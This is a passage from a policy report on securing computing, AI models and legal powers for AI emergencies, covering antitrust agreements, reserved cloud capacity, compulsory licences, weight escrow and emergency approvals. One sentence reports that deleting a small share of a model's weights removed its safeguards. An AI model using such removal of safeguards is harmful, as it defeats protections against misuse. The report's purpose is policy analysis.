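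Section 708 partly guards against cartels by requiring transcripts, allowing inspections and letting officials end an agreement at any time. These safeguards work only if the officials supervising the agreement know enough to tell whether a delay is necessary or just suits the companies. That is fairly easy to judge when companies are waiting for a particular patch, but very hard when they want to slow the whole field.

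Most of the antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) printed seven anonymous answers, and only one expert was open to an exemption. Another cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies shouldn't weigh harm to competition against safety at all. Several preferred business review letters, which the Justice Department can tailor to a particular plan and which are easier to change than a statute.

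Guidance would fill a gap, because the U.S. antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies were working on new ones in July. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that even without new guidelines, developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

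By November, Amodei had turned to principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they include a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. This approach avoids much of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a speed limit set by Congress doesn't need an agreement with its rivals. It also answers Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules.

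Legislation won't arrive within days of an attack, however, so the government could sign a section 708 agreement on computing and patching in peacetime. It could also have the Attorney General approve the agreement's plans of action in advance, so that they only need to be activated in an emergency. If a crisis came first, companies could ask the Justice Department for a letter, as the medical distributors did in 2020, while officials started the slower process that would protect the companies from private lawsuits.

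## Advance purchase contracts and reserved capacity

A voluntary agreement lets rival developers pool their computing but doesn't ensure that any of them has some to spare. To be sure of supplies in a crisis, a government usually has to pay for them before it knows whether it will need them.

### Four ways to pay in advance

A **stockpile** is a store of finished goods. It gives the fastest help if someone keeps it full. American officials handed out about 85 million N95 masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had replaced few of them by the time COVID-19 arrived.

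An **advance purchase contract** commits the government to buy a product on stated terms before the product exists or anyone needs it. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a vaccine that was still in trials. The government would have owed nothing if the vaccine had failed.

An **option on capacity** is a contract that reserves the use of a factory or data center. The government pays the owner a standing fee, and the owner promises to make the facility available within a set time. The government pays separately for whatever it then uses.

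A **subsidy for new plant** helps a firm build a factory or data center that it wouldn't otherwise build. Unless the deal reserves some of the output for the government, the firm can sell it all to other customers, and the government may need a rated order to get any.

| Arrangement | Who loses if the product or supplier fails | Who loses if the crisis never comes |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | The government, which has already paid | The government, as the goods expire |
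| Advance purchase contract | The seller, apart from any deposit | The government, which must still buy |
| Option on capacity | The government loses its fees, unless the contract makes the owner refund them | The government, but only the fees |
| Subsidy for new plant | Mostly the government | Mostly the government, unless the plant finds other customers |

Companies often combine advance purchases with reserved capacity. Nvidia has made billion-dollar deals with six suppliers to expand their production and reserve it, according to Uko's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (2026). The extra supply will arrive from 2027 through 2028. A government that started looking for chips during a crisis would find that other buyers had already paid for much of the capacity.

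### Building before the need is certain

Suppose a vaccine factory costs $100 million and takes six months to build, and the vaccine has a one in four chance of working. If the government waits for the trial results before building, it avoids a 75% chance of wasting $100 million, but if the vaccine works, everyone gets it six months later. Building before the results is better if a six-month delay would cost society more than $300 million, and in a pandemic it would cost far more.

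The company's calculation is different because it earns only the price of the vaccine. If buyers pay nothing for a failure, the company has to make $400 million from a success just to cover the risk of building early. The government can offer a price that high or pay the $100 million for the factory directly. The expected cost is the same. Paying for the factory leaves the government with a building that might suit another vaccine, but gives the company less reason to drop a weak candidate.

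COVID-19 vaccines were worth far more to society than governments paid for them. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja et al., 2021) estimated that the capacity to make 3 billion courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world. It also estimated that capacity for another billion courses a year would have completed widespread vaccination over four months sooner, a benefit it valued at $576 to $989 per course, while governments were paying $6 to $40. Even the lowest estimate was 14 times the highest price, so manufacturers had far too little incentive to expand capacity.

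These figures depend heavily on what a month of pandemic costs. The benefit would also have been smaller if new production lines had taken staff and materials from existing ones.

Ordering more vaccine doses doesn't necessarily lead to new factories. The European Union's advance purchase contract with AstraZeneca required the company only to make "best reasonable efforts" to deliver. In the first quarter of 2021, it supplied about 30 million doses, roughly a quarter of what the EU had expected. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) concludes that governments in a hurry should fund capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure, while still rewarding speed.

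Glennerster, Snyder and Tan later applied this reasoning to future pandemics. They proposed spending $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, enough to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months of a new virus appearing. They estimated an expected net benefit of more than $400 billion. Their estimate relies on the historical record of epidemics, which gives a rough idea of how often severe ones occur. No such record exists for AI emergencies, so any figure for their frequency is much closer to a guess.

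### Title III loans and purchase commitments

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets officials use purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies, but the president normally has to find first that the item is essential to national defense and that industry can't meet the need in time without help, according to the law firm Pillsbury. President Trump made five such determinations in April 2026, all about energy.

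Each kind of support divides the risk differently. A loan leaves most of it with the firm, which has to repay the money, so loans suit a plant that will have ordinary customers. With a loan guarantee, a private bank lends the money and the government repays the bank if the firm can't. A purchase commitment protects the firm against weak demand but not against failure to produce the goods. A grant usually protects it against both.

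Purchase commitments helped expand the aluminum industry during the Korean War. American production rose from 720,000 tons a year in 1950 to 1.5 million by 1954, according to the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. The government promised to buy metal that producers couldn't sell elsewhere, so it would pay less if the market stayed strong.

Agencies now rely mostly on grants. The Pentagon made about 208 Title III investments between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, but the Hudson Institute found few studies of whether this money had increased an industry's capacity. This gap is a serious weakness for emergency planning, because officials need to know how much more an industry could supply and how soon.

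Congress provided $1 billion for the Defense Production Act in July 2025. The Energy Department has since offered up to $425 million of it to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). It also offered up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, which should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in two years. That could help new data centers, but only if officials start well before the centers need the electricity.

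The government has also begun to buy shares. In July 2025 the rare-earth mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock. Shares let taxpayers profit if the company does well, but Title III doesn't explicitly authorize buying them. The Congressional Research Service reports that the pending bill to renew the act would bar the government from using it to acquire 15% or more of a company.

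Other details make Title III awkward for reserved capacity. The DPA Fund can carry only $750 million of uncommitted money into the next year, and the rest goes back to the Treasury, so officials can't save up for a large emergency. The bill would raise this limit to $2 billion but restrict each subsidy to one year, with renewals of up to 180 days. If lawyers classified a standing fee as a subsidy, a cloud company could count on it for only a year at a time.

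The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for Defense Production Act work in fiscal year 2027, more than twice what Congress has provided since 2020. The largest items include chemicals, minerals and munitions. Contracts that agencies sign before Title III's December 11 expiry date would remain valid.

### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s, American airlines commit planes and crews to the Pentagon so that it can move far more troops than its own planes could carry. The commitments have three stages, ranging from a regional crisis to a full national mobilization. In 2021 the fleet had about 450 aircraft from 24 airlines. Once the military assigns a mission, an airline has 24 to 48 hours to have the plane ready.

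In return for committing planes, the airlines get preference for the Pentagon's peacetime transport business instead of a holding fee. That preference gives them a reason to stay in the program for decades.

The military has activated the fleet three times:

- **The Gulf War:** It called up the first stage in August 1990 and the second in January 1991. Commercial planes carried more than 60% of the troops who went by air and about a quarter of the air cargo.
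- **The Iraq War:** It used the first stage again from February to June 2003.
- **The Afghanistan evacuation:** In August 2021 it called up 18 planes from six airlines. They didn't fly into Kabul, but carried evacuees onward from safer bases.

The fleet works well partly because its planes fly paying passengers until the military needs them, which keeps the planes in good repair and the crews in practice. The disadvantage is that during an activation, an airline may have to cancel passengers' flights and may lose customers to rivals.

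### Standing contracts in the European Union

The EU pays vaccine makers to keep production capacity ready. In June 2023 the European Commission signed contracts with companies including Pfizer to reserve enough capacity for up to 325 million doses a year, at a cost of up to €160 million a year, or about 49 cents per dose. If Europe needed the capacity only once in 20 years, it would pay up to €3.2 billion in fees over that period, or about €10 for each dose it could make in the first year of production. The vaccines themselves would cost extra.

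The EU has taken a similar approach to cyberattacks. Its Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created a cybersecurity reserve of private companies that have agreed in advance to help governments and important organizations after a serious attack. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the reserve and has €36 million for three years. Member states that ask for help should get an answer within 48 hours. If nobody needs the responders, officials can use the prepaid hours for preparation, such as testing a hospital's defenses.

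This reserve is small. At an invented but plausible rate of €2,000 a day per specialist, €12 million a year would pay for 200 specialists for 30 days. They could help a few dozen hospitals, but an AI-driven attack might hit hundreds at once.

### The failure in Baltimore

The United States also paid for vaccine plants that would be ready in an emergency, and one of them failed badly. In 2012 the health department chose three sites, including an Emergent BioSolutions plant in Baltimore. Emergent received about $163 million to prepare the plant to produce 50 million doses of pandemic flu vaccine within four months.

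In June 2020 the government gave Emergent an order worth $628 million, mostly to reserve space at the Baltimore plant for COVID-19 vaccines. That same month a manufacturing expert working for the government warned that the company would have trouble finding enough trained staff. Emergent then made the active ingredient for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at the plant.

In early 2021, material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine at Emergent BioSolutions' Baltimore plant, ruining up to 15 million doses. Food and Drug Administration inspectors found dirty conditions and poorly trained workers, and production stopped from April until late July. Congressional investigators later concluded that quality problems at Emergent had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine. The government and the company ended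 their contract in November 2021.

Much of the money had gone to floor space and equipment. But the plant had little experience making vaccines at that scale, and the company had to hire and train people while production was under way. Another of the three sites, in Holly Springs, North Carolina, makes seasonal flu vaccine every year, so its staff stay in practice.

A government could avoid some of this risk by holding back part of the fee until the supplier passes a full-scale test. The supplier would then have a reason to fix problems before a crisis, and officials would learn early if they need a different supplier.

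### When reserved computing is worth the money

Computing suits this kind of contract better than vaccine production does, because a cloud company can quickly switch its servers from one job to another. It can reserve servers for the government without leaving them idle, much as airlines do with planes they reserve for the government. Amazon already rents out spare servers at a steep discount on the condition that it can take them back with two minutes' notice.

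The following example uses invented numbers. Officials want 10,000 servers on call in case of a cyberattack on hospitals:

- **Holding fee:** The normal rent is $200 per server per day. The government pays the cloud company another $20 a day for each server, and the company rents it to customers who accept interruptions. The fee comes to $73 million a year.
- **Probability of need:** Officials think there is a 5% chance of such an attack each year.
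- **Cost of delay:** Without the reserve, they would need ten more days to find the servers. Each day of delay costs the country $200 million.

If an attack happens, the reserve saves ten days, worth $2 billion. With a 5% annual chance of an attack, the expected benefit is $100 million a year, more than the fee. The government pays normal rent for the servers it uses either way, so the rent doesn't affect the comparison.

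The break-even probability is the yearly fee divided by the savings in an emergency. Here it is $73 million divided by $2 billion, or 3.65%. Changing the assumptions can make the reserve look much worse:

| Type of reserve | Delay without it | Yearly cost | Break-even chance of need per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that other customers use until needed | 10 days | $73 million | 3.65% |
| The same, but it works in only four of five emergencies | 10 days | $73 million | About 4.6% |
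| Idle servers at full rent | 10 days | $730 million | 36.5% |
| Servers that other customers use until needed | 1 day | $73 million | 36.5% |
| Idle servers at full rent | 1 day | $730 million | Not worthwhile even if an attack is certain |

The one-day delay represents the case where a rated order quickly gets the government the same servers. If officials can count on such an order, a paid reserve adds little speed. But a rated order takes servers from customers who never agreed to it, such as the bank that lost $750,000 in the earlier example. A reserve interrupts customers who accepted that risk in exchange for a lower price, and it would still work if Congress let the DPA lapse. It is also more useful in countries that have no equivalent of a rated order for services.

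### Proposals for a computing reserve

The American government has considered a computing reserve for emergencies since the pandemic. In March 2020, agencies, universities and companies set up a consortium that gave COVID-19 researchers access to computing. It had a working process within a week and eventually supported more than 100 projects. But it could handle only research that scientists were free to publish, which ruled out most work on cybersecurity. It also delayed other science by diverting computers and staff.

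The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed a permanent reserve of computing capacity, partly modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Federal agencies would buy about 20% more computing than they ordinarily needed and use the extra for normal research. In an emergency, they would hand over a much larger share of their machines. Companies could also join, and the government would reimburse them for cloud computing. A program office would agree on triggers beforehand and run at least one exercise a year. The office and its software would cost about $4 million a year, in addition to the cost of the extra computing.

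Progress has been slow. The reserve's pilot office describes itself as "an initiative to envision a pathway" to rapid access. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, lists a tabletop exercise in December 2024 and a workshop in March 2025 among its activities, but no contracts with cloud companies.

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, wrote to congressional leaders in May 2026 to ask for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff that would let the government run the most advanced models. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. OpenAI would benefit from such a program, since the government would presumably use some of the computing to run OpenAI's models. But Lehane makes a fair point that models improve within months, while new data centers take much longer to build.

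The comparison with oil is less convincing. Oil can sit underground for decades and still be as useful as when the government bought it. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, servers bought now would do only a quarter as much work in five years as new ones at the same price. A contract for a share of a cloud company's newest machines avoids this problem, because the company regularly updates its machines anyway.

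The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a think tank, wants the Pentagon to set up its own reserve. It reports that during the first 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, the military's daily use of AI rose by 4,425%, to about 45 times its starting level, and peaked at 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). A reserve that only doubled the military's normal capacity would have run out almost immediately.

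Server capacity reserved by the military might not help hospitals, since the Pentagon may need it during the same emergency. An attack could also disable the reserved data centers, as one response to the government's 2021 consultation warned. Officials would be safer with contracts in several regions and more than one cloud company.

### Reserving access to a model

Servers are of little use to defenders without a capable model to run on them. A contract can reserve access to a model, but the government then depends on the developer to keep providing it. In June 2026, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 during a supply chain dispute involving Anthropic (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

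The government can protect itself against a dispute with an AI supplier by keeping a copy of the model on its own machines, where it could keep working even if the supplier ended the relationship. Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, runs OpenAI's o3 model on its Venado supercomputer. But an installed model may be useless against attackers who have a newer one, and Lehane already described o3 as "then-frontier" in May 2026, about a year after its release.

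A better contract would cover whichever model is the developer's best when the emergency begins. It could guarantee a minimum amount of use, keep the service running for perhaps 90 days after either side ends the agreement, and name the engineers who would help. The government could withhold part of the fee until after a surprise drill in which the developer runs the model on the reserved servers and hospital staff install the patches it produces.

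## Compulsory licences and the transfer of know-how

A developer that has promised the government access to its model might be unable to provide it during a crisis because attackers have shut down its systems or it has gone bankrupt. Officials would then want another operator, such as a cloud company, to run the model. Governments have long had the power to let another producer make a patented drug or machine. That power is much less useful for AI because a model's weights, unlike a patent, are usually secret.

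### Licences, pools and march-in rights

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. In return, the inventor must publish a description clear enough for a skilled person to follow. A compulsory licence is the state's permission for somebody else to use the invention without the owner's consent, for payment. Several other arrangements resemble it:

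- **Government use:** The state uses the invention itself or through a contractor, without applying for a licence, and pays the owner.
- **March-in rights:** An agency that paid for the research behind an invention makes the owner license it to another company.
- **Patent pool:** Several owners license their patents to one another, and often to outsiders, on standard terms.
- **Negotiated licence:** The owner agrees to the terms, which can include teaching the other company how to make the product.

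A compulsory licence takes away the owner's right to stop the other company, but it doesn't make the owner teach anyone anything.

### Government use and march-in rights in the United States

The American law on government use, section 1498 of title 28, is unusually quick to apply because it requires no declared emergency, formal finding or attempt to negotiate. If a contractor uses a patented invention for the government and with its consent, the owner can't stop the work. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, the owner's remedy is to sue the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation". The Congressional Research Service (1989) explained that courts have treated such use as a taking of the patent and then calculated what the government owes.

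The government often gives its consent through a routine contract clause. Moderna's 2020 contract to supply COVID-19 vaccine contained such a clause. When two companies sued Moderna for patent infringement, the Justice Department told the court in 2023 that the companies had to bring any claim over those doses against the government.

Section 1498 also covers copyrights and chip layouts, but it doesn't mention trade secrets. The Engelberg Center, a research center at New York University, argues that the section could have helped in the summer of 2020, when doctors and patients had to ration the COVID-19 drug remdesivir. Perhaps it could have, but a new manufacturer would still have needed months to start production.

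March-in rights are far slower. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies keep the patents on inventions they make with federal research money. The agency that provided the money can require a licence for another company only if it finds at least one of the following:

- The owner isn't taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use.
- The owner and its licensees aren't reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
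- They aren't meeting a public-use requirement in federal regulations.
- They have broken or never obtained a required agreement to manufacture in the United States.

Agencies have received about a dozen requests to march in but have never done so, according to *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Most requests concerned high prices. Several asked for licences on Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost $178,000 a year. The health department rejected the last of these in 2023, partly because the proceedings would take so long.

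In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Harvard in a letter that the administration was starting the march-in process over the university's patents, Klein reported for CNN. He accused Harvard of breaching the terms of its federal research funding, and the case did not involve a shortage. *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, by the intellectual property law firm MBHB, calls the letter unprecedented.

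March-in rights would rarely help in an AI emergency, even if agencies could use them quickly. They cover only inventions from federally funded research, and the leading developers fund most of their research themselves.

### International rules and the European licence

Countries that grant compulsory licences also have to follow TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Under Article 31, a government must judge each case on its merits, pay the owner adequately, allow an independent review and use the licence mainly to supply its own market. Whoever wants the licence normally has to try to negotiate with the owner first, but a government can waive this step in a national emergency. A declaration that WTO members adopted in Doha in 2001 lets each country decide what counts as a national emergency (reprinted in Scoop's *Declaration On The TRIPS Agreement*).

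The WTO text treats semiconductors more strictly, letting a government license chip technology only for public non-commercial use or to correct anticompetitive behavior. Chips for a government cluster that protects hospitals would probably qualify, but even a severe shortage wouldn't justify a licence to make chips for a cloud company's ordinary customers.

The EU has had its own compulsory licence since January 19, 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025) took effect. Before that, each member state could license only for its own territory, which was awkward when a product's supply chain crossed several borders. The European Commission can now grant one licence for the whole Union, provided that:

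1. The EU has activated one of three crisis procedures, two for health emergencies and one for emergencies in the internal market.
2. Supplying an indispensable product requires the patented invention.
3. Other means, including a voluntary deal, couldn't secure the product within a reasonable time.
4. The owner has had a chance to comment.

The Commission sets the royalty and the maximum quantity. The licensee can't export what it makes, and the licence expires when the crisis procedure ends. A licensed drugmaker would still need a regulator's approval for its version of the product.

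The European licence would do little for AI. It covers patents and similar rights, leaves copyright law unchanged and creates no duty to reveal trade secrets. Negotiators also excluded chips, gas and defense products, according to Press Club Brussels. The Commission can fine a licensee up to €300,000 for breaking the licence's conditions, but it cannot fine an owner who won't explain how the product works.

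### How much the owner's help mattered in past emergencies

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, Wright-Martin and Curtiss held the main aircraft patents, and other manufacturers feared lawsuits. Congress had just given the military $1 million to buy or condemn the patents. That July the manufacturers formed a patent pool instead, which let members use each other's patents for $200 per aircraft. Some historians doubt that the patents had held back production much, since the army had ordered so few planes.

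The pool gave the manufacturers permission to use the patents but not experience. They relied heavily on the British DH-4 for a combat plane. Britain sent a sample, and engineers redrew it for American factories and an American engine. The first American-built DH-4s reached France only in May 1918.

The response to the 2001 anthrax attacks required much less help from the patent's owner. Officials wanted a large stockpile of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that Bayer sold as Cipro. Senator Charles Schumer urged the health department to buy generic versions under section 1498, and Health Secretary Tommy Thompson threatened to find a way around the patent if Bayer didn't cut its price. On October 24 Bayer agreed to sell 100 million tablets at 95 cents each, down from $1.77. The threat was believable because other companies already knew how to make the drug and needed only permission.

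Vaccines are much harder to copy. By early March 2021, Johnson & Johnson had fallen far behind its plan to deliver 12 million doses by the end of February, and it expected to reach only 20 million a month later (American Hospital Association, 2021). President Biden then announced that Merck, a rival that had given up on its own vaccines, would help make Johnson & Johnson's. Merck became the ninth manufacturer in the company's network (CPHI Online, *Merck agrees to support Johnson & Johnson in vaccine manufacturing deal*).

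This arrangement was negotiated and backed by public money. The government used the DPA to provide an initial $105 million to convert and equip Merck's plants, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *BARDA helps facilitate historic Merck-J&J COVID-19 vaccine collaboration*. Merck (2021) announced total federal funding of up to $268.8 million for its pandemic manufacturing. Officials told reporters that the deal should raise supply quickly (Fortune, 2021), but even Merck, a large vaccine company with a willing partner, first had to convert its buildings and learn the process.

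AstraZeneca licensed its vaccine more widely and gave its partners cell and virus stocks as well as instructions. The Serum Institute of India, an experienced manufacturer, produced more than a billion doses by the end of 2021. Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health institute, began that year by bottling an ingredient imported from China. In February 2022, it delivered its first doses using an ingredient made in Brazil.

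In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not share its manufacturing methods, and no other company brought a copy of its vaccine to market. Afrigen, a South African company, reproduced the vaccine from public information, but by February 2022 it had made only laboratory quantities.

### What a second operator would need

A company that wanted to run someone else's AI model would have one advantage over Afrigen, because if it had the weights, it wouldn't need to know how the developer had trained them. *Certified Safe* (2024) says that the weights are essentially a single computer file, and that having them is equivalent to having trained the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

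The operator would also need inference software, which uses the weights to run the model. Engineers with the weights can usually rewrite this software fairly easily, although very small differences sometimes determine whether a model works as expected, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). The operator would need the developer's tools for detecting misuse as well, or it might help the attackers too.

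Rebuilding a model takes training data, training methods, many specialists and months of computing. A government that needed help within days would have no use for a licence to rebuild one.

| Ingredient | To run the model | To rebuild it | Main legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Essential | Not needed | Trade secrecy; copyright is doubtful |
| Inference software | Essential, but replaceable | Essential | Copyright and trade secrecy |
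| Training methods | Not needed | Essential | Trade secrecy and some patents |
| Training data | Not needed | Essential | Trade secrecy, plus other people's copyrights |
| Engineers | A small team | A large team | None that a licence can override; people choose their employer |
| Secure data center | Essential | Essential, and much larger | Ordinary property rights |

Copyright probably doesn't cover model weights, because it requires a human author and an automated process creates them. A court might also exclude them as purely functional. No precedent had settled the question by August 2026, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Meta's experience suggests that copyright also offers little practical protection. In 2023 the company sent takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies of its Llama model,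 but it gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices.

Weak copyright in a model doesn't help officials much, because they don't have the weights. Section 1498 would protect a contractor that copied a developer's software for the government, but the contractor would first need to obtain a copy. In practice, a compulsory licence for a secret model would have to include an order to hand over the weights.

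### Trade secrets and compensation

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. TRIPS requires countries to protect such information, but it sets no terms for compulsory licences of trade secrets as Article 31 does for patents. It has a general exception for essential security interests in wartime or another emergency in international relations.

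In the United States, forced disclosure can count as a taking of property, for which the Constitution requires just compensation. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto objected when a new law let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose pesticide data and use it to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, but that Monsanto's rights depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. The company could have a claim for data submitted under a legal guarantee of confidentiality, but not for data it submitted later, knowing the new rules. The Court also refused to block the law, because Monsanto could sue for compensation after any taking.

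On this reasoning, a developer that agreed to emergency terms before an emergency would have little ground to object when officials used them, and a much weaker claim to payment than a developer that lost its secrets without warning.

Officials would also need a statute that let them take the weights. Section 1498 doesn't cover secrets, and the DPA's general requisition power lapsed in 1953. The DPA's information power is a possible alternative, but Congress granted it for administering the act, so using it to give one company's model to a rival would be hard to justify.

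Compensation normally depends on what the owner lost, and for a model, most of the expected loss could come from the risk of a leak. Suppose a contractor runs a copy for hospitals for 30 days, and the developer loses $20 million in hospital fees. There is also a 5% chance that the copy leaks, which would cost the developer $4 billion in lost business. The expected loss from a leak is therefore $200 million, ten times the lost fees. A court that set compensation at the start would have to guess at that risk. If the developer sued after a leak, the government could argue that it owed nothing for a thief's actions.

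### Wider supply, weaker incentives and more copies

Opponents of compulsory licensing argue that companies will invest less if the state can override their rights. Critics of the EU's regulation warned of a "sword of Damocles" over investment, heise online's *Pandemics, crises & co* reported. The European Parliament's lead negotiator, Adrián Vázquez Lázara, replied that the regulation balanced protecting inventors with getting important products to people quickly. American universities similarly objected to a 2023 proposal to let agencies consider a product's price when deciding whether to use march-in rights, fearing that companies would stop licensing university inventions.

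There is some evidence that compulsory licensing can increase invention. After the First World War, the United States licensed German-owned chemical patents to American companies. The economists Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that American invention rose by about 20% in the affected fields. But those patents belonged to enemy companies, so the result is weak evidence of how a country's own developers would react.

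For AI, the effect on incentives depends heavily on what the state takes. A model may be out of date within a year, so a developer that gets a fair price for a 30-day licence loses little. Training methods are more valuable because developers also use them for later models, and a rival that learns them keeps that knowledge after the licence ends. A second operator doesn't need the methods to run the model, so an emergency law could exclude them.

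The security risk is harder to limit. *Certified Safe* cites RAND research which found that even heavy spending on security may not stop the most capable states from stealing weights. If each site that holds the weights has an independent 2% chance of a theft each year, the annual chance of at least one theft is 2% with one site, 9.6% with five and 18.3% with ten. An operator's hastily built site is probably easier to steal from than the developer's own. Deleting the copy after a month reduces the risk, but only if somebody can verify that the operator kept no other copy.

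A thief could also remove the model's safeguards. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* cites an experiment in which deleting 3% of a model's weights removed them. An agency with the weights could use similar methods, and would then not need to force the developer to retrain the model.

A second operator is worth these risks mainly when the developer can't or won't run the model itself. If the developer only lacks computing power, officials can get it more servers, which would give the hospitals the same extra capacity while leaving the weights under the developer's control.

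### Escrow and licences agreed beforehand

Businesses that depend on a supplier's software sometimes use escrow, in which a neutral company holds the source code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. A similar arrangement for an AI model could cover the encrypted weights, the inference software, the misuse filters and written instructions.

One way to control release is to divide the decryption key among the developer, a government agency and the escrow company so that any two of them can unlock the model. This would prevent the developer from blocking a release alone and the agency from unlocking the model alone. The developer would also have to deposit each new model.

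An untested deposit could easily fail. A few times a year, the second operator could run the deposited model in a secure data center and compare its results with the developer's on the same tasks. These tests would reveal missing files and small software differences that can make a model perform badly, and they would give the operator's engineers practice. The Serum Institute's experience suggests that this practice would save more time in a crisis than any legal document.

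Escrow creates another copy of the model to guard. A cloud company that already hosts the model may be a better second operator than any other, because using it would not create a new site for thieves to attack. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, runs Claude for Amazon's customers. An agreement among the agency, the developer and the cloud company could keep the service running if the developer failed or withdrew.

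*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that new federal procurement standards already require "irrevocable government use rights". It argues that the government really needs open-weight models, whose weights it can hold and modify itself, because no supplier can withdraw them. Keeping one ready as a fallback is sensible and needs no escrow. But attackers can download the same model, and the most capable models are usually closed.

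A right to use a closed model is only as useful as the arrangements for exercising it. The contract should name the second operator, fix the royalty, limit the licence to the emergency and require proof of deletion. It should also settle who pays if the weights leak. A developer is much more likely to sign if the government accepts that cost.

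## Emergency approvals and protection from liability

An emergency approval temporarily permits the use of a product before it has passed the ordinary approval process. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine this way in December 2020, but this gave rivals no right to copy it. A compulsory licence is a separate permission to copy a product, and doesn't include permission to use it.

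### How emergency use authorization works

An emergency use authorization lets Americans use an unapproved drug, vaccine or medical device, or an approved one for a new purpose. The process has five steps:

1. The secretary of homeland security, defense or health makes a formal finding about the threat, as the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA’s Related Authorities* (2018) describes. The threat must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, or certain dangers to the military.
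2. The health secretary declares that circumstances justify emergency authorizations for a type of product, such as tests. This declaration is separate from a public health emergency under section 319 and can outlast it.
3. The FDA checks the product against four criteria. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, the product "may be effective", its known and potential benefits must outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative may be available, according to the FDA.
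4. The FDA attaches conditions. Patients normally get a fact sheet, for example, and makers of unapproved products have to report serious side effects.
5. The FDA revises the authorization as evidence arrives. It can revoke it if the emergency has passed, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if public health otherwise requires it.

The "may be effective" test requires less evidence than ordinary approval, as Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) note, but the FDA can ask for more. Because healthy people would take COVID-19 vaccines, the agency asked for at least two months of follow-up on half of each trial's participants. Pfizer applied on November 20, 2020 with results from a trial of about 44,000 people and received emergency authorization three weeks later. Full approval followed in August 2021.

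The FDA acted on much weaker evidence in March 2020, when it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospitalized COVID-19 patients. In early June a large British trial found that the drug didn't reduce deaths. The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, citing the lack of benefit and reports of serious heart problems. The revocation came only 11 weeks after the authorization, but it depended on researchers who had kept running a proper trial while doctors were already prescribing the drug.

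The FDA sometimes revokes an authorization for reasons other than product failure. It revoked the authorization for Cellex's antibody test at the company's request, after Cellex had stopped distributing the test, according to the agency's *Historical Information about Device Emergency Use Authorizations*.

Emergency authorizations can also remain in effect long after most people would say the emergency had ended. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did not move to end the COVID-19 declarations until June 2026. *HHS Terminates COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declarations* (Rhoades and Valcarcel, 2026) reported that the declarations for devices would end after 180 days and those for drugs and vaccines after a year. These periods give manufacturers time to seek ordinary approval, and patients already using an unapproved product can sometimes continue, according to FDA's *FAQs*.

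### The PREP Act and its compensation fund

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, or PREP Act, can protect makers of medical products from lawsuits, which permission to sell the products doesn't do. The health secretary issues a declaration naming the threat, the products and the period of protection. Manufacturers, distributors and the people who give the products to patients then become immune from nearly all claims for resulting losses. The main exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which has to be worse than even gross negligence. The plaintiff has to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

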